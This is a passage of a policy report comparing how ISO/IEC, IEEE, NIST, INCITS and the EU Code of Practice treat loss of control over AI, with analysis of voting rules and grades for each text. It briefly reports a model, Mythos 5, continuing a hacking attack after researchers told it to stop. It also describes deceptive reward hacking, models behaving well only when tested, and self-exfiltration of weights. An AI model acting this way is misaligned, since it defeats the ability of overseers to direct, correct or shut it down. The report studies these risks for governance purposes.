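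This weakens the case that the agreement rule keeps warnings from being published, because a bare majority can legitimately publish one, though it does not help a minority. Documents published this way may also carry less authority, and Roberts and Ziosi heard that the faster procedures get less rigorous scrutiny, which makes them easier for companies to capture.

A Technical Report is the easiest place to put an uncomfortable subject because it cannot contain requirements or recommendations, so members who would oppose a requirement have little reason to object. Moving a risk from a standard to a report is therefore an easy compromise, with much the same effect as moving it from a requirement to a note.

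### IEEE ballots

At IEEE, the voters are individuals or organisations, not countries. Under the IEEE Standards Association's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, each draft has its own balloting group. Voters classify themselves by interest, for example as producers or users, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and fewer than 30% of those ballots may be abstentions. Of the yes and no votes, at least 75% must be yes. As at ISO and IEC, a no vote without comments does not count towards this figure.

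Under these rules, a group of 100 can approve a standard with 40 yes votes. If 75 people return ballots and 22 of them abstain, 53 votes remain, and 40 is just over 75% of them. With the same turnout and abstentions, 14 no votes could block the draft.

Producers can hold at most a third of the votes, so they cannot pass a standard by themselves. They can still block one if they vote together, because a draft fails when more than a quarter of the votes go against it. Academics could do the same if enough of them voted together.

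Unlike a show of hands, IEEE balloting lets an expert who alone knows a decisive fact put it in front of every voter, as long as it is not confidential. If the drafters cannot resolve a negative vote that came with comments, they must send the comments to the whole balloting group, word for word, with the objector's name and their own response. Everyone can then change their vote. The expert has to raise the fact early, though, because once a draft has 75% approval, the drafters need only consider comments on changed parts or on objections that are still open. They can also rule an objection out of scope if they give reasons, and if all of a voter's comments are out of scope, the negative vote may not be counted.

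The IEEE Standards Board then has to approve the standard, also by 75%. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* allow appeals to the board over procedure but not over technical decisions, and the board does not consider claims that rest solely on ethics. A participant who believes that a committee followed the procedure but left out the most dangerous failure therefore has no grounds for appeal to the board.

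IEEE can issue a trial-use standard, which lasts at most three years, when a technology is very new or when a draft has many negative votes that the drafters cannot resolve. Trial-use standards go through the normal ballot, but opponents may find a text easier to accept when it has an expiry date.

### Who takes part

The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed were fairly positive about the range of countries in AI standards work, but said that civil society groups, small companies and the Global South were underrepresented. Taking part requires too much money and time. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Members from the Global South often abstained, and under the quarter rule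 each abstention makes the negative votes a larger share of the total.

Not all large AI developers use this influence. Interviewees said several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent. These companies have no tradition of standards work and little commercial need for it, because their models can function without a shared technical standard. The committee's links with the government institutes that test advanced models also appeared weak. If so, SC 42 lacks many of the people with the most direct evidence about loss of control, which would limit its coverage of the subject under any voting rule, including a simple majority.

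The interviewees said ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to write. They said efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions on which the group had almost agreed. A committee that wants more dissenting voices must therefore either finish the standard later or spend less time on each argument.

Interviewees said that committees tend to turn disputes about values into procedural or technical questions. One said that discussion tends to settle on what counts as a proper procedure. An ISO/IEC report on bias, for example, treats bias as one kind of inaccuracy and leaves aside the question of fairness. Conflicting laws also make international agreement difficult. One participant said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in the UK.

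Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness, but their findings on attendance and timetables should also apply to catastrophic risk, because the same committees would handle both subjects. Their findings on values apply less well. People disagree about what fairness is, but hardly anyone disputes that losing control of a powerful AI system would be bad. People mostly disagree about how likely that is. A committee could still handle this disagreement in the same way, by requiring companies to have a process for assessing severe risks without specifying which risks to assess or how much risk is too much.

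Figures on membership are scarce. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources for members of JTC 21, the committee that writes European standards for the EU AI Act, and found 143. Of these, 55% worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from academia and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The list is incomplete, since the European Commission had told the Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, and people who sell their expertise may be more likely to advertise their membership online. Membership records published by some national committees show a similar pattern. Two of the 89 members of the UK's committee came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 in the Netherlands came from industry.

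The European Commission acknowledged that industry provides most of the participants and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It cannot easily check who the participants work for. In reply to a later inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it said it had told the campaign group that the department responsible had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. IEEE requires participants to disclose their employer and anyone else who pays for their participation. If one company dominates an IEEE group, the default remedy is to count its participants' votes as one.

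A chair has to judge consensus by listening to what participants say. An expert with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory of seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and express very similar opinions, and it turned out they all had the same line manager. A chair who did not know that could have mistaken one company's view for broad international agreement.

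A committee's membership can also settle a question before anyone thinks to raise it. The Commission says that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, addresses risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and the European committee said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged this approach until the European committee considered using it for regulation. The difference is large for tail risks, because a company can lose no more than everything it has. An accident that kills 10,000 people may therefore threaten its survival about as much as one that kills 10 million. If nobody objected, the requirement for consensus did not cause the problem. The same expert said that lobbying often kept ISO/IEC provisions as recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. This account is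 anonymous and comes from a campaign group's report, but it describes a use of the blocking power that the thresholds create.

### What commercial stakes do to agreement

The best measurements of how conflicting interests affect a consensus process come from *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010), which uses records from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF writes many of the standards the internet runs on. It has no formal vote, and a working group's chair decides when there is "rough consensus". Between 1993 and 2003, the IETF changed from a largely academic community into one where companies had a lot to gain or lose.

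The IETF publishes standards, but also informational and experimental documents that it does not endorse. Standards and unendorsed documents go through the same review, often in the same working group. Companies have little reason to fight over the unendorsed documents, so Simcoe used them to estimate how long the review takes without conflict. Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the share of addresses on each group's mailing list that belonged to private-sector organisations, which the paper calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

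Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to agree on a standard, compared with the other documents. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of almost eight months. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates of about 4 to 12 days per point. Proposals by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because these authors were less able or willing to offer concessions.

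Eight months would be more than a fifth of the 36 months that an ISO/IEC project has. The effect could be larger for AI safety, because internet companies needed some common standard for their products to work together, while a developer that dislikes a safety test does not need a common standard. But delay is not always wasteful, because in the bargaining model that Simcoe uses, proposals improve while the committee argues. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, treat consensus as a war of attrition, in which the choice depends on who holds out, and find that it can do better or worse than immediately picking a proposal at random.

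Simcoe measured how long standards took, not what they contained, so the study cannot show that conflict makes standards weaker. It does include a hint of this, because people at the IETF said that disputed standards were sometimes published as documents without an endorsement, and that the reverse did not happen. That resembles a committee's decision to put a contested requirement in a Technical Report.

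### A demanding standard for rare disasters

IEC 61508 shows that consensus committees can deal with rare and terrible events. It covers functional safety, the reliability of systems that have to act to prevent an accident, such as the controls that shut down a chemical reactor before it explodes. IEC published the first edition in parts between 1998 and 2000 and a second in 2010. Other committees have adapted it for cars, railways, machinery and the process industries.

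The standard defines four safety integrity levels, which set numerical requirements for events that most engineers will never see. At level 1, a protective system that operates only occasionally may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times it is needed. At level 4, the range is between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. For systems that operate continuously, level 4 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years.

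Suppose a reactor would overheat once every ten years, and the company and its regulator will accept an explosion no more than once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system must then fail less than once in every 1,000 demands, which calls for level 3. The committee left it to the people responsible for the plant to estimate how often a reactor overheats and decide how many explosions a society should tolerate. It agreed only on what each answer would require of them, so it could write a strict precaution without first settling the probability.

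Other circumstances also helped. Nobody in the 1990s could call industrial disasters speculative, because the Flixborough explosion had killed 28 people in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform had killed 167 in 1988. Manufacturers had records of how often valves and sensors failed. Companies already faced demands for evidence of safety, since the UK's safety regulator had published guidance on programmable control systems in 1987. A common standard also let suppliers sell the same certified component in many countries. Many companies were therefore better off with a strict common standard than with none, which removed much of their incentive to hold out. The work also took more than a decade, longer than today's 36-month limit.

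Loss of control lacks most of these advantages. There is no record of past catastrophes and no agreed figure for how often a system would escape control without protection. But missing failure rates need not prevent a committee from setting requirements. The IEC drafters knew they could not calculate a credible failure rate for software design errors, so they specified development and testing methods that become more rigorous at each level, and required assessment by an independent organisation at the highest. Long before AI had caused any disaster, their tables on software also advised against using it to correct faults, at every level except the lowest.

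A harder problem is that IEC 61508 was written for equipment that breaks or contains mistakes. The fear about advanced AI is that a system might learn to get around its safety controls, which a reactor does not do. Engineers would need methods that still work when the system can recognise that it is being tested, and there is no established set of them for a committee to adopt. SC 42 has started to connect functional safety and AI in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 document that Roberts and Ziosi list among the existing safety standards, but it contains no requirements because it is a Technical Report.

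## What do published AI standards say about loss of control?

In early 2019, SC 42 had only a few AI projects, and its group on trustworthiness was still drafting three technical reports. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) warned that the finished standards might leave out much of what mattered for long-term safety. ISO and IEC were mainly trying to make markets more efficient, IEEE was addressing ethical concerns, and Cihon feared that neither effort would reach safety practices in fundamental AI research. He counted "existential threats to human life" among the dangers of weak oversight, though he did not use the phrase "loss of control". Standards bodies have since published or drafted enough texts to test his warning.

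### Why Cihon expected a gap

Cihon's explanation was that standards that let products work together spread almost by themselves, because every company that adopts one gains customers. Standards that make companies pay to protect other people need pressure from regulators, customers or the public. Such standards can succeed. By 2017 companies had obtained more than 360,000 certificates under ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, although certifying a single facility can cost over $100,000. They did so largely for their reputation with regulators and customers.

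When a company trains a powerful model for research and uses it only internally, there is no buyer to ask for a certificate. Cihon concluded that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers, and he found the leading AI laboratories "conspicuously absent" from the standards committees.

He saw consensus as an advantage. Committees knew how to settle technical disputes, often through small changes of wording, and he thought this would help them decide which AI research was mature enough to standardise. He predicted the gap for reasons other than consensus, so if his warning has come true, that is not in itself evidence against consensus rules.

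### Five grades

A text can deal with loss of control more or less seriously. The grades below run from weakest to strongest.

1. Absent: the text does not mention it.
2. Named: the text mentions it but asks for no particular action.
3. To be assessed: an organisation has to estimate how likely or how harmful it would be.
4. To be treated: an organisation has to reduce the risk, for example with tests or a means of intervention.
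5. Tied to a stop condition: the text describes circumstances in which an organisation should stop developing or using the system.

A requirement for a stop button meets the fourth grade but not the fifth, because it lets an operator halt a system but doesn't specify when the operator should do so.

ISO, IEC and IEEE sell most of their standards, so the grades for those documents are based on free previews, tables of contents, official scopes and the committees' own descriptions. A document gets no grade if these sources are not enough to determine one.

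### The general management standards

A summary of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, lists annexes on control objectives, implementing controls and sources of risk. OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance on managing AI risk that any organisation can adapt to its circumstances.

Neither public description mentions loss of control. When SC 42 proposed a new project on generative AI in October 2024, it wrote that 23894 had no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI, and did not go into detail about the consequences of particular risks or how to judge their likelihood. It added that 42001 had no controls for generative AI risks. These gaps make a specific requirement on loss of control unlikely, though the phrase could still appear in either standard.

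Standards of this kind apply to the risks that an organisation itself identifies. Suppose two companies use the same powerful model. One lists loss of control as a risk, estimates its probability and adds safeguards. The other lists only privacy and inaccurate answers. Both can have an orderly process for the risks they listed, so an auditor who looks mainly at the process may be equally satisfied with both.

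The contents list of ISO/IEC (2022) shows that the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has a clause on general and narrow AI. The standard also defines controllability, on the principle that an external agent, rather than the system itself, controls an AI system. A vocabulary can do little more than name a risk. It can also be slow to change. An amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), finished its enquiry stage in November 2025, and the European version is due in March 2027, more than four years after the release of ChatGPT.

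### A specification about control

SC 42 has nevertheless written a document on keeping control of AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, is a Technical Specification, the type of document that needs two-thirds support. According to ISO/IEC's timeline, the project was already in its pre-draft stage in August 2021, so the committee took up the subject before ChatGPT was released.

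The specification defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to "unwanted consequences or loss of control". Every other state is unsafe, and a note classifies uncertain states as unsafe too. SC 42 thus agreed on a cautious definition rather than leaving a disputed risk out.

In an "out of control state", the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". To be controllable, it must be able to show its state to a controller, for instance through logs or visible behaviour, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Clause 7.2 contains requirements on controllability, with a separate part for systems that keep learning, and clause 9 covers testing. The document therefore gets the fourth grade, the highest of any ISO/IEC text considered here.

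But the definitions, like IEC 61508, are better suited to machines that malfunction than to machines that resist control. The listed causes of an out-of-control state are interrupted communication, system "defection" (presumably a defect), limited resources and security, although the list is open-ended. Read literally, "cannot" would exclude a system that receives an instruction and is able to carry it out but does something else. Mythos 5 is an example. In replays of the July hacking incident, it sometimes kept attacking after researchers had told it not to, although as far as anyone knows it was able to comply. TS 8200 would still class its behaviour as unsafe, because the consequences were unwanted, but the definition closest to the catastrophe people fear would not apply.

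The condition about the system showing its state has a similar weakness. A controller can learn little from logs and visible behaviour about a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The definition also allows the controller to be "another external agent" instead of a person, so a company could meet it by putting one AI system in charge of another, with no human in control of either.

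The definitions also don't distinguish between a delivery robot that stops responding to its operator and a system that copies itself onto thousands of computers, since both are out of control. SC 42 has named the risk and asked organisations to treat it, but has not indicated how severe it could be.

### The draft on generative AI

The October 2024 proposal was for a further specification, TS 25568. The proposal form, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists nine risks, and loss of control is not one of them. The listed risks include easier access to malware and to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, false outputs, manipulation of users who rely too heavily on AI, leaks of sensitive information and copyright breaches.

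Loss of control appears in the draft that SC 42 attached to the form. Clause 5.2 of ISO's draft of the same title tells organisations to "avoid uncontrollable model autonomy" and gives two examples. One is deceptive reward hacking, in which a model learns to act differently when people are not supervising it because this earns a higher reward. The other is auto-induced distributional shift, in which a model changes the inputs it will receive later. For example, a video recommender might gradually make its users' tastes more extreme and therefore easier to predict.

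In a table of risk sources, the draft also warns that emergent capabilities, "self-iteration" and continuous learning can cause uncontrollable autonomy, and that a model may manipulate the rewards it receives during training with human feedback. The first draft covered loss of control even though the proposed project leader had an email address at Alibaba, a large technology company.

The draft is still graded only "named" because it is unfinished. It has headings for assessing the consequences and likelihood of each problem, including autonomy, but no text beneath them. The clauses on treatment and controls are also empty. If SC 42 fills them in as planned, the published version could reach the fourth grade.

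The draft uses the word "catastrophic" in a different clause, 5.3, which asks that generated *knowledge* pose no catastrophic threat. Its examples include weapons information, hacking and mass deception, all of which involve people using what a model produces. The draft lists uncontrollable autonomy under "human autonomy", next to accidental misspecification of a system's goals. A company that followed this layout closely might rate help with a biological weapon as a possible catastrophe and a deceptive model as an operating fault. This is a first draft, though, so it would be unwise to read much into its headings.

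According to ISO/IEC's record, the project had reached the committee-draft stage by 8 May 2026. ISO's public page gives the scope of that draft but not the text, so outsiders cannot yet see whether the clause on autonomy is still in it. When ISO publishes the specification, they will be able to compare it with the 2024 draft, which is possible for few other AI standards. Outsiders would learn even more if SC 42 also released the comments from national bodies.

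### Human oversight in ISO and European drafts

Another draft, ISO/IEC 42105 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*), extends TS 8200 and reached the enquiry stage in November 2025. Its scope includes guidance on "human control and monitoring", which is directly relevant to loss of control, but does not indicate whether the draft deals with a system that resists oversight. This report does not grade the draft.

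The European committee is writing a text with more legal force on the same subject. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the British edition of a draft issued in July 2026. BSI says it contains both requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

The AI Act already sets out much of what human oversight must achieve. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that people must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system with something like a stop button. A standard that turned these duties into testable requirements would receive the fourth grade for everyday loss of control.

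The Act deals with the severe version of loss of control elsewhere. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), risks related to loss of control over a model fall under the additional obligations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which an EU code of practice spells out. If the oversight standard turns out to contain little about a model that evades its developer, the most likely reason is that lawmakers had assigned that problem to a different document before the committee started writing.

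### What happened to IEEE's chapter on superintelligence

IEEE began its 7000 series of AI standards in 2016. The projects it listed in 2017 cover subjects such as transparency, data privacy, algorithmic bias, nudging and wellbeing, but no title mentions loss of control. The closest is P7009, on fail-safe design. Cihon singled it out for researchers interested in long-term safety because IEEE promised "clear procedures for measuring, testing, and certifying" that a system can fail safely. That promise comes from a project plan, which shows what the committee intended to write and is not enough to grade the standard.

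The standards grew out of a wider IEEE initiative on ethics, which also produced *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE released a first draft of that document in December 2016, partly to find broad consensus, and a second a year later. Both drafts had a chapter on the safety of superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The 2019 edition does not include that chapter.

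IEEE explained in the acknowledgements that "for timing reasons" it could not include the chapters from three committees, which covered AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality. It left open publishing the chapters later, once they had completed review and IEEE had accepted them.

The timing explanation may be true but incomplete. The chapters on AGI and autonomous weapons were among the eight in the 2016 draft, so they had already been through two rounds of public comment. Four of the five sections that IEEE added only in 2017 made it into the final edition. IEEE also reviewed the chapters for maturity, consistency with its policy statements, and whether they would let it stay neutral in areas where it might later become active. Warnings about superintelligence and positions on autonomous weapons are more likely to raise concerns about neutrality than a chapter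 on wellbeing.

IEEE left out three of the drafts' 13 sections. If it had picked the three at random, the chance of dropping both AGI and autonomous weapons would have been 11 in 286, or about 4%. This suggests that IEEE may have dropped them because they were controversial, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it is easy to decide which two subjects were the most controversial after seeing which ones were left out. The third, extended reality, was not obviously controversial.

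This is the closest thing in AI standards to evidence that a risk was discounted, since earlier drafts covered it and the final text did not. But there is no record of an objection. The AGI committee had access to the initiative's leadership, because one of its two chairs, Richard Mallah, also sat on the executive committee. The decision to drop the chapter seems to have come from a review before publication, not from a vote in which a minority blocked it. IEEE's governing board for standards nevertheless praised the initiative for achieving "extraordinary consensus in such complex and vast matters", which was presumably easier to reach with two of the most disputed subjects left out.

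### A sceptical paper that nobody had to agree on

In 2023, IEEE started P3395, a project for a standard on safeguards and controls for AI models. Ten contributors, including the project's chair, published *AI Horizon Scanning* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024) to identify subjects that standards should address. The paper discusses catastrophe from AGI and carries a prominent notice that it is not a consensus document.

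The paper plays down the risk from AGI, so IEEE does not seem to have been distancing itself from alarming claims. Cortês and colleagues write that some of them, as physicists, do not believe AGI poses an immediate risk, and that worry about an AGI "apocalypse" may be distracting people from the real dangers of existing AI. They compare predictions of doom with the fears that radio would end democracy, and suggest that such thinking teaches people helplessness. They cite Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who takes the risk seriously, but reply that weak arguments against AGI do not show that it is near. They also cite a claim, which now looks wrong, that progress towards AGI had stalled.

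The notice reflects the paper's status and would make as much sense on a paper that predicted catastrophe. The paper represents only its ten authors, IEEE did not put it to a ballot, and, according to the disclaimer, neither IEEE nor its standards association has adopted it as a position.

The paper is more useful as evidence about membership. The chair and several colleagues had already published, without needing anyone else's consent, their view that loss of control was a distraction. If the finished standard gives the subject little space, the need for agreement may not be the reason. They did take other large-scale failures seriously. The paper gives a lot of attention to how a single fault can spread through critical infrastructure, using a real disaster, the CrowdStrike software failure of July 2024, as its example.

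### Two American efforts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It consulted the public on drafts but did not need commenters to agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (June 2022) urged NIST to address rare and severe outcomes.

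NIST's final framework, from January 2023, advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, until they can manage those risks. It also asks organisations for a way to disengage or deactivate systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. The framework therefore receives the fifth grade, although the advice to stop covers catastrophic risks in general and each organisation decides whether one is present.

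NIST's companion profile on generative AI, from July 2024, is more specific but weaker on loss of control. It lists 12 risks, including CBRN information and threats to information security, but not loss of control. NIST said it had focused on risks with existing empirical evidence and had not considered speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That same month, NIST issued a draft on the most capable models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), whose title limits it to harm that people do with AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the think tank IAPS, mentions supplementary guidance by outside researchers that begins to extend NIST's framework to catastrophic risks.

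A newer project comes close to the kind of standard Cihon thought unlikely. ANSI's notice *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (16 June 2026) invited people to help write a framework for the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models. INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, runs the project under the number 594202x and describes it as consensus-based. The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, endorsed the project in the notice and was due to moderate a conference session about it in July. So the companies that were missing in 2019 now have at least a representative close to the work.

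The notice gives two examples of risks, advanced cybersecurity threats and biological threats, and does not mention loss of control. But the examples are not a complete list, and the chair of the INCITS committee speaks of "increasingly autonomous and capable systems" and of emergent risks, which could easily include loss of control. The notice is also only a short invitation, so it is poor evidence of what the standard will contain. INCITS does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026.

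### The grades together

| Document | Grade | Clause or passage | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | Apparently absent | SC 42 found no controls for generative AI risks | Summaries |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | Apparently absent | SC 42 found no risk sources for generative AI | Summaries |
| ISO/IEC 22989, vocabulary | No grade | Defines controllability (3.5.6) | Contents list |
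| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | To be treated | "Out of control state" (3.31), requirements (7.2) | Preview with definitions and contents list |
| ISO/IEC 42105, human oversight (draft) | No grade | "Human control and monitoring" | Scope |
| ISO TS 25568, generative AI (2024 draft) | Named | "Avoid uncontrollable model autonomy" (5.2) | Full first draft |
| IEEE 7000 series | No grade | P7009, on fail-safe design, comes closest | Titles and one project plan |
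| BSI EN 18229-3, human oversight (draft) | No grade | Requirements for human oversight | Scope |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Stop condition, for catastrophic risks in general | Development and deployment should cease | Full text |
| NIST generative AI profile | Absent from its list | Twelve risks, including CBRN information | Full text |
| ANSI notice for INCITS 594202x | Absent from the notice | Cyber and biological threats | Notice only |

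Cihon's warning was partly right, because none of these texts clearly requires a developer to assess the chance of a catastrophic loss of control during research, before there is a product. But ISO committees have not ignored control altogether, and a consensus body wrote the most detailed text on it.

### Do these standards name any harms?

The most innocent explanation for the gaps is that general management standards name few specific harms. ISO 14001 sets no pollutant limits, and nobody infers that its drafters thought pollution unimportant. A hospital, a bank and an AI laboratory can all use ISO/IEC 23894. If its drafters had singled out loss of control, a hospital could fairly have asked why they left out wrong doses of medicine. This explanation seems sufficient for ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, so their omissions are hardly evidence that the drafters discounted loss of control.

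The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers began writing frontier safety frameworks because conventional risk management may be inadequate for some severe risks. Developers have to use these frameworks to prepare for capabilities that have not yet emerged, whereas a general standard mostly organises how a company handles risks it already recognises.

The explanation does not work for documents that do list severe harms. The TS 25568 proposal form, NIST's generative AI profile and the INCITS notice all mention biological threats and some form of cyber threat, but none lists loss of control. The disasters they name are ones in which a person misuses the technology.

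These three cases are not independent, however. SC 42's draft warns of "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content", which is the name of one of NIST's 12 categories, so the drafters had probably borrowed from NIST. NIST's profile also shows the pattern, even though NIST could have added loss of control without winning a ballot. NIST left out speculative risks because of a rule about evidence. That rule makes misuse risks easier to include, because a laboratory can measure how much a model helps a novice to write malware, while in 2024 there was little comparable evidence about models escaping control. SC 42 went further than NIST's list by including uncontrollable autonomy in its first draft, although the national bodies had not yet given their views.

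The INCITS notice could not have cited the July hacking incident, which happened a month later, but the people now drafting the standard can. If their text still covers only misuse, it will be harder to attribute the omission to a lack of evidence.

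## Do texts written without a consensus rule treat loss of control differently?

If the need for agreement keeps loss of control out of AI standards, texts that needed less agreement should address the risk more fully. Four kinds of text allow a comparison: an EU code written by appointed experts, the frameworks that AI companies write for themselves, a California law passed by majority vote, and a framework issued by Chinese state bodies. All of them cover loss of control or something close to it, and some go further than any ISO text. But they also differ from standards in purpose, date and authorship, which alone might explain the result.

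### Who wrote the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and was drafted on the assumption that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

The Commission's AI Office chose the authors, who were independent chairs and vice-chairs with no financial interest in the outcome. Nine of them led the three working groups on severe risks. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation and 354 responses to a survey on the first draft. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000. Participants could comment on the text but had no vote on it.

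The Code had no consensus rule, but companies still had some power over the text because a voluntary code is useless if nobody signs it. The drafters therefore had good reason to want consent, above all from the largest developers. Torchio and Goodger describe how companies, particularly foreign ones, opposed strict rules and repeatedly said they would not sign, and how US officials also tried to influence the discussions. The chairs wrote in December 2024 that they were still seeking "broad agreement on the structure and principles of the Code". In the end, only one of the largest companies refused to sign.

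### The list of risks, draft by draft

The Code lists the systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) that every signatory must address. The first draft, which CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates to 14 November 2024, listed six: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination.

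| Draft | Mandatory risks | Loss of control | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six | Mandatory, with automated AI research listed separately | Mandatory |
| December 2024 | Five | Mandatory, renamed "loss of human oversight" and merged with automated AI research | Mandatory |
| March 2025 | Four | Mandatory, under its old name | Optional |
| July 2025 | Four | Mandatory, with a fuller definition | An example to consider when looking for further risks |

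Two organisations with different concerns asked the chairs to give loss of control less prominence. CDT Europe (2024), a civil society group that works on human rights in technology, argued that the first draft put speculative dangers ahead of harms people were already suffering. It called loss of control "fuzzily conceptualised" and wanted the list of risks either ordered from least to most speculative or clearly marked as unranked. It also asked the chairs to add invasions of privacy, sexual images of children, and intimate images made without consent.

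The second draft, which the European Commission published on 19 December, mentioned all three only on a secondary list of risks to consider. Loss of control stayed on the main list, and its description became more specific, with evading oversight and a tendency to deceive as examples.

The other objection came from Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. After the third draft, Hugging Face wrote in its *EU AI Act* (2025) that loss of control was "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It argued that small and open developers could not prove they had dealt with a risk that had no scientifically accepted test. It suggested moving loss of control, CBRN weapons and manipulation to the optional list, at least until the next review. The chairs kept all three on the mandatory list.

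In a standards committee, opponents with just over a quarter of the votes could have blocked the draft, but here they could only try to persuade nine people, and they failed. We do not know how many of the other participants shared their view, so the clause might have passed a ballot too.

Discrimination lost its place as a mandatory risk, though there was much more evidence for it. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the drafters read the AI Act as covering only risks that arise from the special capabilities of the most advanced models, and thought other laws dealt better with fundamental rights. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds another reason, that the companies building products on a model know more about how people will use it. CDT replied that the other laws leave large gaps, and pointed to research in which larger models showed more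 prejudice against speakers of African American English.

Torchio and Goodger report that critics accused the drafters of putting corporate interests ahead of human rights. Neither that accusation nor the legal explanation shows who asked for the change. Whatever the reason, the chairs made it optional to address a well-documented harm but kept it mandatory to address a disputed catastrophe, the opposite of what critics of consensus fear committees will do.

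### What the Code requires

The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines loss of control as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes. Unlike ISO TS 8200's "out of control state", this definition covers a model that can obey but sometimes does not, as happened with Mythos 5.

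A company that signs the Code has to take several steps for each of the four mandatory risks:

1. It describes scenarios in which the risk might occur.
2. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
3. It defines measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do.
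5. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce the risk and repeat the assessment.

This puts the Code in the highest of the five grades used for the published standards, because it ties loss of control to a stop condition. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also reaches that grade, but only for catastrophic risks in general. The Code also has detailed rules. For instance, if a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, its developer must report this within five days of learning that the model was involved.

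The main weakness is that each company decides what counts as acceptable. A company can also give its estimate in words that convey no magnitude, and the chapter's own examples include "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Torchio and Goodger worry that regulators may learn too late about a danger that arose during development or internal use, because they receive the full report only when a company releases a model.

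### A different rule about evidence

The Code's chairs had more freedom than a committee, and they also used a different test for which risks to include. In the second draft, they looked for risks that major international reports recognised and that developers could assess with methods that "exist or can reasonably be developed". They also wrote that measures should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm". The final chapter includes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

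This is nearly the opposite of the test NIST used to exclude loss of control from its generative AI profile, less than four months before the Code's first draft included it. Neither NIST nor the Code's chairs needed the consent of the people they consulted, so a choice about evidence alone can determine whether a text includes the risk.

### What the chairs gave up

The same chairs weakened other parts of their text. The first draft would have required the safety report on a model to match the one the company used internally to make decisions. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and might lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could study severe risks. Oliver and colleagues removed the requirement and asked only for the reasoning behind each decision.

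The second draft encouraged companies to publish their frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. According to CDT, the third draft required companies to publish only what was necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. The final version has a similar condition.

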